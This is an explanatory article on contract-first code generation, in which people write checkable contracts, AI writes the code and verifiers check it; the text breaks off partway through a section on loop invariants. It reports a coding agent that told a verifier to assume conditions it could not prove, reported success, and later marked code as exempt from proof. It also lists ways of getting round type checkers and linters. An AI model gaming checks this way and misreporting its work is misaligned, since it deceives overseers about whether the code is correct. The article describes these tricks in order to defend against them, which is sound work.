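# Contract-first generation: human-written contracts for AI-written code

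## What a contract is and how the work is divided

In contract-first generation, a person writes what a program must do in a form a machine can check, an AI system writes the code, and a separate program checks the code against what the person wrote. A *specification* is any statement of what a program should do, from a line in an email to a page of logic. The *contract* is the part of a specification that a machine can check. It covers the types of the inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold before and after each function runs, the conditions that must hold throughout, and the state changes the system permits. The *implementation* is the executable code that must satisfy the contract.

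### Who does what

The more familiar way to get code from a language model is to describe the program in ordinary prose, then read or try out the result. The looser form of this is called *vibe coding*. One problem is that a prose requirement can contain gaps and small mistakes. Meyer (2025) points out in *AI for software engineering* that human programmers fill the gaps with common sense and quietly correct the mistakes. A generator that follows the requirement faithfully will build the mistakes into the code.

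Reading the code is also a problem, because wrong code often looks right and small error rates compound. Meyer repeats a 1970 calculation by Edsger Dijkstra. If each module of a program has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and the chances are independent, then a program of a thousand modules has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of being correct. For five thousand modules, the chance is below 1%. Real errors are hardly independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a reviewer would have to be extremely thorough to catch enough of the errors, and AI agents now write code faster than anyone can review it.

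Contract-first work replaces most of that reading with a mechanical check. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) used a bare version of the procedure to test language models. *Vericoding* is the paper's term for having an AI write both the code and the proof that it meets a given formal contract. The model receives a file with a complete contract and blanks for the code and proof, and it returns text to fill the blanks. A script searches that text for known tricks that bypass checking, inserts it into the file, and runs a *verifier*, a program that accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets its contract for all permitted inputs. If the verifier rejects the file, the model receives the error messages and can try again. It had five attempts on most tasks.

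The AI writes the code and also the hints that a verifier usually needs to connect a program with its contract, such as intermediate facts that hold halfway through a calculation. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) classes these hints as proof annotations, separate from both the specification and the implementation. Writing them used to be a large part of the work of verification.

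This arrangement works only if the AI is not allowed to edit the contract. An agent that cannot get its code accepted can either improve the code or weaken the check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that weakened the check while working on a post-quantum encryption scheme. It could not prove some of the required conditions, so it instructed the verifier to assume them and reported success. A person caught this. After a new rule in the agent's instructions forbade it, the agent began marking whole stretches of code as exempt from proof.

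Written instructions are therefore a weak safeguard, and several groups enforce the rule by other means. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified repositories, uses markers to limit which regions an agent may modify. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, freezes each contract after review, and a script then blocks the implementing agent from writing to the frozen files. When he tested this set-up by planting defects, the enforcement tools let defects through in six places, which he then repaired. Freezing also protects only the text of a contract and does not ensure that the contract is correct.

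*ATLAS* (2025), a system for producing verified programs in bulk, is less strict. It lets the model write out the contract again alongside the code, then compares the copy with the original. Each function must keep exactly its original entry conditions, because an extra one could reduce the range of inputs the code has to handle. It must also keep all its original exit conditions, but the model may add more, since these only add requirements for the code to meet.

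A serious objection to fixing the contract first is Meyer's view that in practice nobody gets either the specification or the implementation right in one go. People specify a little and implement a little, in either order, try to verify the result, and then correct whichever side is wrong. This seems right as a description of how verified software is developed, and it would rule out any version of contract-first generation that never let the contract change. The working versions do allow changes. In Philipp's system, an agent that finds a contract unworkable may report the conflict with evidence but may not resolve it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which changing the specification during proof work requires escalation and explicit human approval. Who may change the contract therefore matters more than whether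 the contract or the code was written first.

A person does not always draft the contract. In both of Philipp's projects, agents wrote most of the contracts and a human reviewed them. The exception in the earlier project was a hash map (a lookup table), where a person wrote the contracts. The method in its pure form uses human-written contracts, but in the larger projects it is currently more common for a human to approve contracts that agents wrote.

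### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A *precondition* is what must be true when a function is called. A *postcondition* is what the function must make true by the time it returns. The standard notation puts them on either side of the program:

{P} C {Q}

In plain words: if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. This is a *Hoare triple*, after the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who introduced it in 1969. (Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, put the braces around the program instead and wrote P{Q}R. The meaning is the same.)

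Because of the words "and C finishes", a triple covers only runs that end. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The triple has no precondition beyond the numbers being non-negative integers, and its postcondition is that x = r + y × q with r smaller than y. The triple is true even when y is zero, because the loop then never ends. Ruling out the endless loop requires a separate proof of termination, which here would need the extra precondition y > 0.

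An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach or, for a loop, at every pass through it. When the same program divides 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5 × q equals 17 at each stage. By Hoare's rule for loops, if a condition is true before the loop starts, and one pass through the body never makes it false, then it is true after any number of passes. The loop stops when its test becomes false, which means that r < y, and this and the invariant together are the postcondition. These few lines of reasoning cover every pair of numbers without the need to try any of them.

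Preconditions and postconditions also establish which part of a program is at fault when something goes wrong. *ET*, a tutorial for the programming language Eiffel, explains this with a bank account whose deposit function requires a non-negative sum. If another part of the program calls the function with −50, the bug is in the caller, but if the sum is valid and the balance comes out wrong, the bug is in the function. The tutorial concludes that the function should not test its own precondition, since that is the caller's job. It also warns against using preconditions to catch bad input from users. A contract is between two pieces of software, so the program needs an ordinary check on what a person types before it makes the call.

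### A contract for a money transfer

For example, a ledger might hold accounts, each with a balance in whole units of money, and have a function transfer(from, to, amount) that moves money from one account to another. The function's contract requires the amount to be positive and at most the sender's balance. After the transfer, the sender's balance must be lower by the amount, the receiver's must be higher by the amount, and all other balances must be unchanged. No balance may ever be negative.

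Write B(a) for the balance of account a before the call and B′(a) for its balance afterwards. In symbols:

- Precondition: from ≠ to, and 0 < amount ≤ B(from).
- Postcondition: B′(from) = B(from) − amount, and B′(to) = B(to) + amount, and B′(a) = B(a) for every other account a.
- Invariant: B(a) ≥ 0 for every account a.

If Alice has 100, Bob 20 and Carol 50, then after transfer(Alice, Bob, 30) they must have 70, 50 and 50.

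Any code that meets the precondition and postcondition also preserves the invariant. Suppose all balances are non-negative before the call. The sender's new balance is B(from) − amount, which the precondition guarantees is at least zero. The receiver's balance goes up, and the others don't change. If every other operation on the ledger also preserves the invariant, no sequence of operations can produce an overdraft. The total amount of money stays constant because the −amount and the +amount cancel.

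The condition from ≠ to appears in the symbols but not in the words, and it is easy to leave out. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) gives a nearly identical transfer contract for an online bank, with a proof that the total never changes. The proof cancels the changes to "the two affected accounts" against each other, so as written it works only if there are two accounts, but nothing in the contract excludes a transfer from an account to itself. If Alice has 100 and transfers 30 to herself, the postcondition requires her balance to be both 70 and 130, which no implementation can achieve. Code that subtracts 30 and then adds 30 leaves her with 100, but code that reads both balances first, then writes 70 and then 130, leaves her with 130 and so creates money. The contract can exclude this case, as above, or include a clause under which a transfer to oneself changes nothing.

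A similar choice arises when the sender has too little money. The contract above treats such a call as the caller's mistake and doesn't specify what happens. Farchi instead pairs each successful transfer with an explicit failure case in which all balances stay the same. Either approach is defensible, but someone has to choose one, because an AI working from a prose description might reasonably raise an error, return a failure code or do nothing.

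The contract needs the clause "no other balance has changed", even though it looks redundant. Without it, code that moved 30 from Alice to Bob and also emptied Carol's account would pass. A contract that some wrong implementation satisfies is a *weak contract*. A verifier cannot detect one because it has no access to the requirement the person had in mind.

### What each kind of check covers

Methods for checking code against a contract like this one differ in how many of the program's possible runs they cover and how much of the contract they can handle.

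| Kind of check | What it covers | What it can establish | On the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Every run | Simple facts | The amount is a whole number; "from" is an account |
| Proof | Every permitted input | Rich facts | Both balances change by exactly the amount, and no others change |
| Model checking | Every reachable state of a model | Rich facts about the model | No sequence of transfers makes a balance negative |
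| Run-time checks | The runs that occur in use | Anything the program can compute | The total was the same before and after this transfer |
| Tests | The runs that somebody sets up | Anything the test can compute | Sending 30 from a balance of 100 leaves 70 |

Types require the least extra work of these. A compiler checks them before the program runs, and in many languages programmers write them anyway. But an ordinary type describes a value on its own. It can exclude a transfer of "banana" units and, with some care, a transfer of −5, but it can't require the amount to be at most the sender's current balance, because that depends on the state of the ledger when the call is made.

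Proof can handle that condition for every case at once. If the two balances and the amount are each 64-bit numbers, they have 2^192 possible combinations, around 6 × 10^57, and no test suite will cover a noticeable fraction of them. Proof requires annotations, computing time and a contract that is precise enough for a proof.

A *state machine* describes a system as a set of states, a starting state and the permitted steps between states. *Model checking* means searching the machine's reachable states for one that breaks an invariant. A ledger with three accounts and five coins in total has only 21 states, so a program can try every transfer from every one of them. The result applies to the description. *Conformance*, which means that the running code behaves like the description, needs separate evidence.

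Run-time checks and tests have the advantage of examining the real program, but they cover only the runs that happen. Eiffel lets the programmer switch checking on or off for each class. By default it checks only preconditions, and its tutorial recommends checking everything during development and little or nothing in the released version, so a contract may go unchecked when customers are using the program.

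Farchi's bank simulation compared the total amount of money before and after each transfer, and the totals matched in every run. He rightly checked further, since a condition may hold in every run only because no run took a path that could break it. He asked the AI what a run would have to include for the check to count as covering the invariant. The AI's list included successful and refused transfers, transfers between different users, and several transfers in one step. He judged the list adequate, and AI-generated code then reported 100% coverage of it. But the list omits transfers from an account to itself, the one case that his proof also missed.

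For this reason practitioners tend to combine the methods. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp ranks proof first because a completed proof covers all inputs. He ranks tests against published reference values lower because, although exact, they cover only specific inputs. He uses both, along with trials against independent implementations of the same protocols, and the lower-ranked checks revealed defects that every proof had missed.

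### Where the idea comes from

Very little of this began with AI. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the field to three papers: Alan Turing's of 1949 on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's of 1967, and Hoare's of 1969. Hoare wrote that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project. He expected proof to be worthwhile in the end, but not to spread until much more powerful proof techniques existed. He also observed that one can always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Contract-first generation more or less relies on this principle. If the contract is good enough, it should not matter who or what wrote the code, or whether an AI later rewrites it from scratch.

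In 1986, Bertrand Meyer described the idea in commercial terms as *design by contract*, in connection with his design of the Eiffel programming language. A function is a supplier, the code that calls it is a client, and each benefits from the other's obligations. Eiffel could check contracts while a program ran, so programmers got some use out of them without proving anything. In *invariant-based programming*, which grew out of Dijkstra's idea of developing a program together with its proof, the programmer writes the invariants before the program statements. In both methods, the same people normally wrote the contract and the code.

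The phrase "contract-first" comes from web services, where programs exchange messages over a network. Walls (2006) called himself a fanatic for it in *My contract-first wishlist*. The developer writes a description of the messages and operations before writing the code that serves them, whereas under "contract-last" a tool generates the description from existing code. *Why Contract First?*, a chapter in the manual for Spring, a Java framework, gives the practical reason for writing the description first. A generated description may change each time the code changes, and then everyone who uses the service has to be told and may have to alter their own programs. Such a contract fixes the form of the messages. It could require that a transfer request contain two account numbers and an amount, but it would not stop the service from crediting the wrong account.

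AI-written code revived interest in the stricter, logical kind of contract from about 2023. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues wrote that interest in benchmarks for machine-written proofs and verified code had grown over the previous two years. They attribute the long neglect of formal verification to the human labour it takes, which is much greater than for ordinary programming. AI systems seem to have greatly reduced that labour. In a comparison Philipp gives, a junior developer needed about six weeks to implement FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme, and prove the implementation free of run-time errors such as overflows. With an AI agent, a comparable job took roughly six hours of human supervision. Philipp acknowledges that this is a single case, and neither proof established that the code computes the right function.

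## Interfaces written as types

Suppose the ledger's transfer function takes three whole numbers: the sender's account number, the receiver's account number and the amount. A caller can supply these in six orders, and all six compile. If an AI writes transfer(30, alice, bob), it has ordered a payment out of account 30.

The usual remedy is to give the values different types. A function's *signature* is the part its callers rely on: its name, the types of its inputs and the type of its result. A stricter signature for transfer would be:

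transfer(from: AccountId, to: AccountId, amount: PositiveAmount) → Done or InsufficientFunds

AccountId and PositiveAmount may both be stored as plain numbers, but the compiler treats them as unrelated types, so it now rejects four of the six argument orders. PositiveAmount also excludes negative sums, because the only way to create one is to call a *constructor*, a small function that rejects any number below 1. The program runs this check once, when the number comes in, and later code doesn't have to repeat it. The result type also specifies what happens when the sender has too little money.

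The two remaining orders, transfer(alice, bob, 30) and transfer(bob, alice, 30), differ only in who pays whom. Their arguments have the same types, so the compiler accepts both. Separate types for senders and receivers would not help much, since someone still has to label Alice as the sender and can get that wrong. A transfer from an account to itself is easier to exclude. The function can take a pair of accounts instead of two separate accounts, and the constructor for pairs can reject a pair made of the same account twice.

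A signature is a very weak contract. This one also doesn't require the function to move any money, so code that ignores its inputs and always returns Done has the right type.

### From ordinary types to dependent types

Ordinary types require the writer to add a few words per function and some code to convert plain numbers into AccountIds. Choosing types that cannot represent forbidden states takes more thought. Suppose an account record has a yes/no field for "closed" and an optional closing date. Two of the four possible combinations are invalid: an open account with a closing date and a closed account without one. If an account is instead either Open, with a balance, or Closed, with a date, no AI-written function can produce the invalid combinations. A closed account also can't hold money, because it has no field for a balance.

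This creates more work later. If the bank decides that it also needs frozen accounts, every function that distinguishes open from closed accounts needs a third case. The compiler can list those functions, but someone still has to decide what each one should do with a frozen account.

A *refinement type* is an ordinary type plus a condition on the value. This is enough to tie an amount to a balance:

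withdraw(b: Int where b ≥ 0, a: Int where 0 < a ≤ b) → r: Int where r = b − a

At each call, the type checker turns the conditions into a logical question and passes it to an automatic solver. The checker accepts the call if the code has just tested that a ≤ b, since the solver can use that fact, and rejects it without the test. The solver can also work out from r = b − a and a ≤ b that r is at least zero, so the result can be the starting balance of the next withdrawal.

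The writer has to state the conditions precisely and limit them to what the solver can decide, usually comparisons and simple arithmetic. In exchange, the code needs fewer annotations than it would under a full verifier. *Flux* (2022), which adds refinement types to Rust, compares itself with Prusti, a Rust verifier for which the programmer writes loop invariants. On the benchmark programs, those invariants came to 9% of the lines of code on average and 24% at worst. Flux needed none, because it infers them. It also attaches conditions to the elements of a list, so a list of non-negative balances needs no separate statement about every position in it. This saving matters less if an AI writes the annotations, but the person still has to get the conditions in the signatures right.

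A *dependent type* contains a value, such as a length or a matrix dimension:

multiply: Matrix m n → Matrix n p → Matrix m p

Because n appears in both inputs, the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows. The compiler accepts a 2×3 matrix times a 3×4 matrix and infers that the result is 2×4, but it rejects a 2×3 matrix times a 2×4 matrix. With an ordinary Matrix type, which doesn't include dimensions, the compiler would accept both products, and the mismatch would appear only when the program runs. However, a function that always returns an m-by-p matrix of zeros would also satisfy the signature.

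In principle, a rich enough system of dependent types can express the whole transfer contract, including the postcondition. Writing code of the right type then amounts to proving the code correct, which is how the proof language Lean works. But dependent types can be laborious to work with. If a program joins a list of length m to a list of length n, the result has length m + n, and the type checker may reject it where a function expects length n + m until someone proves that the two are equal. If the sizes come from a file, the program has to compare them and pass along evidence that they match. For most interfaces, distinct types and types that make bad states impossible to write are probably the best choice, since most programmers can read them without training in logic.

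### Sending the compiler's errors back

The simplest way to steer an AI with types is to let it finish writing the code, compile it, and return any error messages for another attempt. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 in Idris, a dependently typed language with about 2,300 public repositories on GitHub, compared with 24 million for Python. GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 exercises from Exercism, a practice site for programmers, at the first attempt (the gains reported later in the paper add up only if it was 23). On overlapping sets of Exercism exercises, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang.

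Returning the site's failed tests to the model raised the total to 27, and five rounds did no better than one. Access to an Idris reference manual raised it to 34. The researchers then compiled each program locally and returned the compiler's errors or, once the program compiled, any failed tests. With up to 20 such rounds, GPT-5 solved 54 of the 56.

Li and Krishnamachari credit the compiler's messages for most of this, and most rounds on the difficult exercises did go to fixing compile errors. But the winning method also allowed four times as many rounds as the test-only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the compiler's contribution. It also provides little evidence about rich types, since the exercises printed in the paper have ordinary signatures. One exercise, where the program must produce a character's replies to various remarks, has the signature String → String. A function that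 always returns "Whatever." would have that type too. The difficulty in this exercise came from Idris's syntax and libraries, and the model needed five rounds to overcome it.

### Discarding tokens that cannot fit

Feedback on a finished program arrives late. An early mistake can shape everything the model writes after it, and the model then receives a pile of errors at once. *Type-constrained decoding* acts earlier. A language model writes code one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The constrained decoder checks each draw, and if the new token would leave no way to finish a well-typed program, it sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. In symbols, if L is the set of well-typed programs, the decoder keeps the text s only if

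there is some continuation s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L.

An ordinary compiler checks only complete programs, so it can't tell whether a half-written one can still be finished without type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that does this for a subset of TypeScript. In one example, a half-written function has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into a string and finds `.toString()`. It allows the model to write `.toString()` but blocks a comma, which would fix the argument as a number. Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote the comma, and the program did not compile.

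The experiment used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and short programming exercises from two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. About 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so a check on syntax alone would have prevented few of them. With the type constraint, compile errors in newly written functions fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Median generation time rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

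The gains in working code were much smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average for new functions, 5% for translations from Python and 37% for repairs of programs that had failed to compile. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, the pass rate on new HumanEval functions rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most of the failing programs had already compiled and were wrong for other reasons.

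Because the checker covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues used the constraint only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) instead applied the same checker to the same six models on every task, and the result reversed. Unconstrained generation did better in all but two configurations, and in those two the difference was not significant. With little randomness in sampling, Qwen2.5 32B passed the HumanEval tests 82.3% of the time without the constraint and 72.3% with it. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the figures were 35.7% and 32.0%.

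The main cause was valid code that the checker rejected. For example, it does not support a call to a function that the program defines further down. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them. One of these called isPalindrome and defined it below the call. Under the constraint, the checker blocked that name partway through, and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else, so the resulting program was well typed but wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

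*AdapTrack* (2025) describes an even larger distortion, in which a constraint raised the probability of one library call, `matrix_power`, from 0.20% to 57.70%. This can happen because the decoder filters one token at a time. If the first letters of a name are likely and only one permitted name begins with them, that name gets all of their probability, however unsuitable it is.

Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models to write code that the checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's HumanEval score with the constraint to 77.6%, still below its 82.0% without the constraint.

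There is less evidence on 2026 models. The same researchers tested one recent model, Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, but only on the syntax of TOML, a format for configuration files. Constraining output to a complete grammar raised Gemma 2 2B's exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1%, while the newer model scored 62.5% with or without the constraint. When they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, the newer model's score fell to 1.9%, even though the change doesn't limit what a TOML file can express.

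The two studies are compatible. Constrained decoding seems useful for a second attempt after a program fails to compile, but harmful as a default unless the checker accepts nearly everything the real compiler does. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with closed models available only through an API.

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the researchers behind the original method, tries a design that avoids both problems. It checks a Rust program while the model is still writing it. The tool completes the unfinished program with placeholders that fit any type, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on it. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can revise what it has already written, whereas a constrained decoder can only block the next token.

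The tool is meant never to reject a partial program that still has a valid completion. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this for a small Rust-like language and argue informally, feature by feature, that it holds for Rust itself. They tested seven models, including closed frontier ones, on translating C projects to Rust and on using recently changed libraries. The method reduced compile errors and produced more correct code in most combinations of model and task, compared with giving feedback after the program is finished.

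### Modules written separately

A fixed signature also lets several agents work at once. One can write transfer while another writes the monthly statement that calls it, and neither has to read the other's code. *AECP* (2026), a protocol for teams of coding agents, turns each shared interface into a *stub*, a file with the right signatures but no working code. The stub sits where the finished module will go, and agents that depend on the module import the stub until the real code arrives. A script then compares the new code's names, signatures and types with the contract, without running the code, and looks for leftover stubs. If the contract changes later, the system marks the dependent modules as out of date, and the agents responsible have to adapt them.

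*LACUNA* (2026) does something similar for a single gap in a program. The programmer writes a request in prose where a value should go, and the Scala compiler infers the value's type from the surrounding code. A model writes the missing code while the program is running. Before any of that code executes, the system type-checks it against the expected type and the variables available at that point.

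*Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, Findings of ACL 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. In its system, an AI agent writes the contract from a person's loose description of a program, and a second agent reviews the draft. The contract lists the requirements, the files, and the classes and method signatures in each file. Other agents then write the files in parallel, working from the contract instead of each other's code, and further agents check the results against the contract.

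Agents may also change this contract. In one run, the agent writing collision detection for a game assumed that the player had a width and a height, but another agent had followed the contract, which listed only position and health. A reviewing agent added the missing attributes to the contract and sent the task back. The repair was sensible, but the stricter systems in the previous section reserve this kind of change for a human.

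Lin and colleagues tested the method on five games, with ten runs of each. Writing the files in parallel took about a third less time than writing them in sequence on the simplest game, and less than half the time on the hardest (232 seconds against 510). The quality scores hardly changed. Without the contract, however, the agents lost track of parts of the work, and the score fell from 100% to 85% on the simplest game, a version of five-in-a-row, and from 100% to 65% on an aeroplane shooting game.

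The method scored 47% on the hardest game, a dungeon crawler in at least 15 files. That score is the average of three marks: 90% for starting and running without a crash, 20% for responding properly to the player, and 30% for following the rules of the game. So the files fitted together but the game mostly didn't work, which is about what one would expect from a contract that is mostly signatures.

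The model was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, limited to 16,000 tokens of context. OpenHands, an agent framework without such a contract, scored 30% on the dungeon game with the same model. Google's Gemini Studio, which had a newer model, a far longer context and no explicit contract, scored 63% in 72 seconds. A shared contract evidently helps a model that can't fit the whole project in its context, but it is less clear how much it helps current models.

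### Ways around the type checker

Types are only useful if the code respects them, and most languages let code bypass them. A *cast* makes the compiler treat a value as having another type. In TypeScript, a programmer can cast −5 to PositiveAmount without running the constructor's test. TypeScript's *any* type turns off most checking for a value, and a value can have this type even if the programmer never wrote it. The standard function for reading JSON, a common data format, returns any, so code can treat outside data as an account without a cast. In Rust, an *unsafe* block allows certain operations that the compiler cannot check, such as reading memory through a raw pointer.

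Some evasions need no special language feature. In Rust, a function body that only crashes fits every result type. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues rely on this for their placeholders, but an agent could also submit such a body as finished work. All of these evasions resemble what Philipp's agent did when it told the verifier to assume what it could not prove.

Banning every escape hatch would be too strict for some projects. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add types to old JavaScript programs. When they cannot remove a type error without changing what the program does, they insert a comment that suppresses the error. If the error reveals a real bug, they mark it for a person to review. After each edit, a script compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agents to any change in behaviour.

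For new code, the rules can be tighter. Some belong in the compiler's settings and others in a *linter*, a program that checks code for patterns the project bans. Rust's `forbid(unsafe_code)` setting turns every `unsafe` block in a package into a compile error, and no later line in the package can lift the ban. The ban doesn't cover the libraries the package uses. TypeScript's strict mode rejects many values that would become `any` because they have no declared type, but it accepts an explicit `any`. Banning explicit `any` requires a linter rule, and banning casts and suppression comments requires separate ones. Clippy, the standard linter for Rust, has optional rules against deliberate crashes and unfinished-code markers.

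Linters can usually be bypassed too, with a comment that turns off a rule for one line or file. ESLint, the main linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, can ignore such comments, but only when run with an option to do so. An agent that can edit the linter's configuration can remove the rules altogether, so the configuration needs the same protection as the contract. Where a project needs a cast or an unsafe block, a person can review and approve that one use.

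## Proving that code meets its preconditions and postconditions

Even when code can't bypass the type system, a type checker will accept a transfer function that moves no money. A verifier can reject that function because it checks the code against the whole contract for every permitted input. *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs* (Barnett and Leino, 2005) describes the usual design, in which the verifier turns the program and its contract into a single logical formula and passes it to an automatic prover. If the prover proves the formula true for all values of the variables, the code meets the contract.

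### Working backwards from the postcondition

The formula relies on the *weakest precondition*, which Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s. The weakest precondition of code C for a condition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees Q holds at the end.

For example, suppose the line b := b − amount (where := means "becomes") must leave b ≥ 0. Replacing b in the postcondition with the expression assigned to it gives the weakest precondition, b − amount ≥ 0, or equivalently amount ≤ b. The ledger's contract also contains this condition, but here it comes from a calculation, so nobody has to think of it.

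A function with precondition P and postcondition Q is correct if P implies wp(C, Q), and this implication is the formula the verifier needs. Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, gives rules for computing it, which for ordinary programs come to the following:

- Assignment: wp(x := E, Q) is Q with E in place of x.
- Sequence: wp(S; T, Q) is wp(S, wp(T, Q)), so the calculation starts at the last line and moves up.
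- Choice: wp(if B then S else T, Q) is "if B is true then wp(S, Q), and if B is false then wp(T, Q)".
- Assertion: wp(assert E, Q) is "E and Q".
- Assumption: wp(assume E, Q) is "E implies Q".

The verifier must prove an asserted condition but accepts an assumed one without proof. Where the code calls another function, the verifier asserts that function's precondition, discards any facts about variables the function may change, and then assumes the function's postcondition, all without using the function's body.

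*Getting Started with Dafny*, Koenig and Leino's tutorial for a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes a correct absolute-value function, Abs, whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. Dafny can't prove that Abs(3) is 3, because it uses only a function's contract when it checks the callers, and a function that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. The advantage of this approach is that an AI can rewrite a function without anyone having to redo the proofs of its callers, as long as the contract stays the same.

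The choice rule copies Q into both branches, so thirty if-statements in a row would produce 2^30 copies, more than a billion. Leino describes a remedy from ESC/Java, an early checker for Java programs. The tool gives a variable a new name each time its value changes, which turns assignments into plain equations. The formula then grows only with the square of the program's length. Barnett and Leino later made it grow in proportion to the length.

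### The transfer to oneself

Suppose an AI has written the body of transfer(from, to, amount) like this:

1. s := B(from)
2. r := B(to)
3. B(from) := s − amount
4. B(to) := r + amount

Suppose also that the contract has the precondition 0 < amount ≤ B(from) but does not require the accounts to differ. Its only postcondition is that the transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged. In symbols, the postcondition is Σ = T, where Σ is the sum of all balances at the current point in the program and T is the sum before the call.

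Overwriting a balance changes Σ by the new value minus the old one. Line 4 replaces B(to) with r + amount, so just before line 4, Σ − B(to) + r + amount must equal T. Line 3 changes B(from), which also changes B(to) if `from` and `to` are the same account, so the rest of the proof has two cases.

| Point in the program | What must be true if from ≠ to | What must be true if from = to |
|---|---|---|
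| After line 4 | Σ = T | Σ = T |
| Before line 4 | Σ − B(to) + r + amount = T | Σ − B(to) + r + amount = T |
| Before line 3 | Σ − B(from) − B(to) + s + r = T | Σ − B(from) + r + amount = T |
| Before line 2 | Σ − B(from) + s = T | Σ + amount = T |
| Before line 1 | Σ = T | Σ + amount = T |

Before line 1, the program has not changed anything, so Σ equals T by definition. The condition is then always true if the accounts differ, but if they are the same, it is true only when the amount is zero. The weakest precondition is therefore "from ≠ to, or amount = 0".

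The contract doesn't guarantee this, because it permits the first section's example, where Alice has 100, sends 30 to herself and ends up with 130.

### Searching for a counterexample

The verifier now has to settle whether the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition:

(0 < amount and amount ≤ B(from)) implies (from ≠ to or amount = 0)

It passes the formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides such formulas automatically. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) The solver works by looking for a counterexample. Leino notes that Simplify, the prover used by ESC/Java, negates the formula and looks for values that make the negation true, and current solvers do the same. Here the negation requires four things at once:

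0 < amount, amount ≤ B(from), from = to, amount ≠ 0

A modern solver treats each comparison as either true or false. It picks a combination of these values that satisfies the formula's logical structure, then uses specialised procedures for arithmetic, equality and tables to check whether that combination is possible. If it isn't (for example, because it needs an amount below 5 and above 7), the solver rules it out and tries another. In this case the four conditions are compatible. The solver could return Alice as both sender and receiver, with a balance of 100 and an amount of 30, or with a balance and amount of 1.

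If the contract also requires from ≠ to, the negation is true only if the accounts are both different and the same. No values can satisfy that, so the solver has proved the formula for every combination of balances and amounts without checking each one.

Sometimes the solver finds neither a counterexample nor a proof. Koenig and Leino give two main reasons why Dafny may report an error: the code and its annotations don't match, or they match but Dafny can't prove it. They warn that it can be hard to tell which reason applies.

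The ledger's total, Σ, illustrates the second problem. With three named accounts, Σ is the sum of three numbers, and the solver can handle it alone. If the number of accounts is unknown, Σ needs a recursive definition, and proving that overwriting one balance changes Σ by the new value minus the old takes induction. Solvers usually can't do induction automatically, according to the guide for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Someone has to write the induction out as a *lemma*, a small helper result, and in vericoding the AI does this.

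### A contract that no code can meet

The ledger's full contract is stricter because it specifies each account's new balance. Working backwards through the same four lines gives the same weakest precondition, and the solver can return the same counterexample, but the problem is now in a different place.

Under the contract that only conserves the total, the code is at fault, and an AI can repair it by reading the receiver's balance after reducing the sender's:

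1. B(from) := B(from) − amount
2. B(to) := B(to) + amount

This conserves the total whether or not the two accounts differ.

Under the full contract, no repair is possible, because the clash between 70 and 130 in the first section arises for every positive amount. If sender and receiver are the same account, with balance x before the call and x′ after it, the conditions on the two balances become:

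x′ = x − amount and x′ = x + amount

Together, the postconditions imply that 2 × amount = 0, which contradicts the precondition that the amount is positive, so any code that returns breaks at least one postcondition. An agent that isn't allowed to edit the contract could rewrite the function forever without success, and the error messages would look the same as those for an ordinary bug.

The contract therefore needs the precondition from ≠ to. With it, both versions of the code pass, but the verifier must now also prove that the two accounts differ wherever verified code calls transfer. The calling code usually makes this provable by testing for it first.

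### Loops and their invariants

Working backwards line by line fails at a loop, because the verifier can't know how many times the program will go round it. For example, this loop pays 5 coins into an empty account n times:

1. i := 0, b := 0
2. while i < n: b := b + 5, i := i + 1

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is b = 5n. A suitable invariant is "b = 5i and i ≤ n".

Barnett and Leino describe how a verifier uses the invariant to cut the loop open. It checks the invariant on arrival at the loop, then throws away everything it has established about the variables the loop changes (here i and b) and keeps only the invariant. From that point it follows the code once through the body, and separately past the end of the loop. This leaves three formulas without any loop in them:

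- Start: 0 = 5 × 0 and 0 ≤ n. This is true because n ≥ 0.
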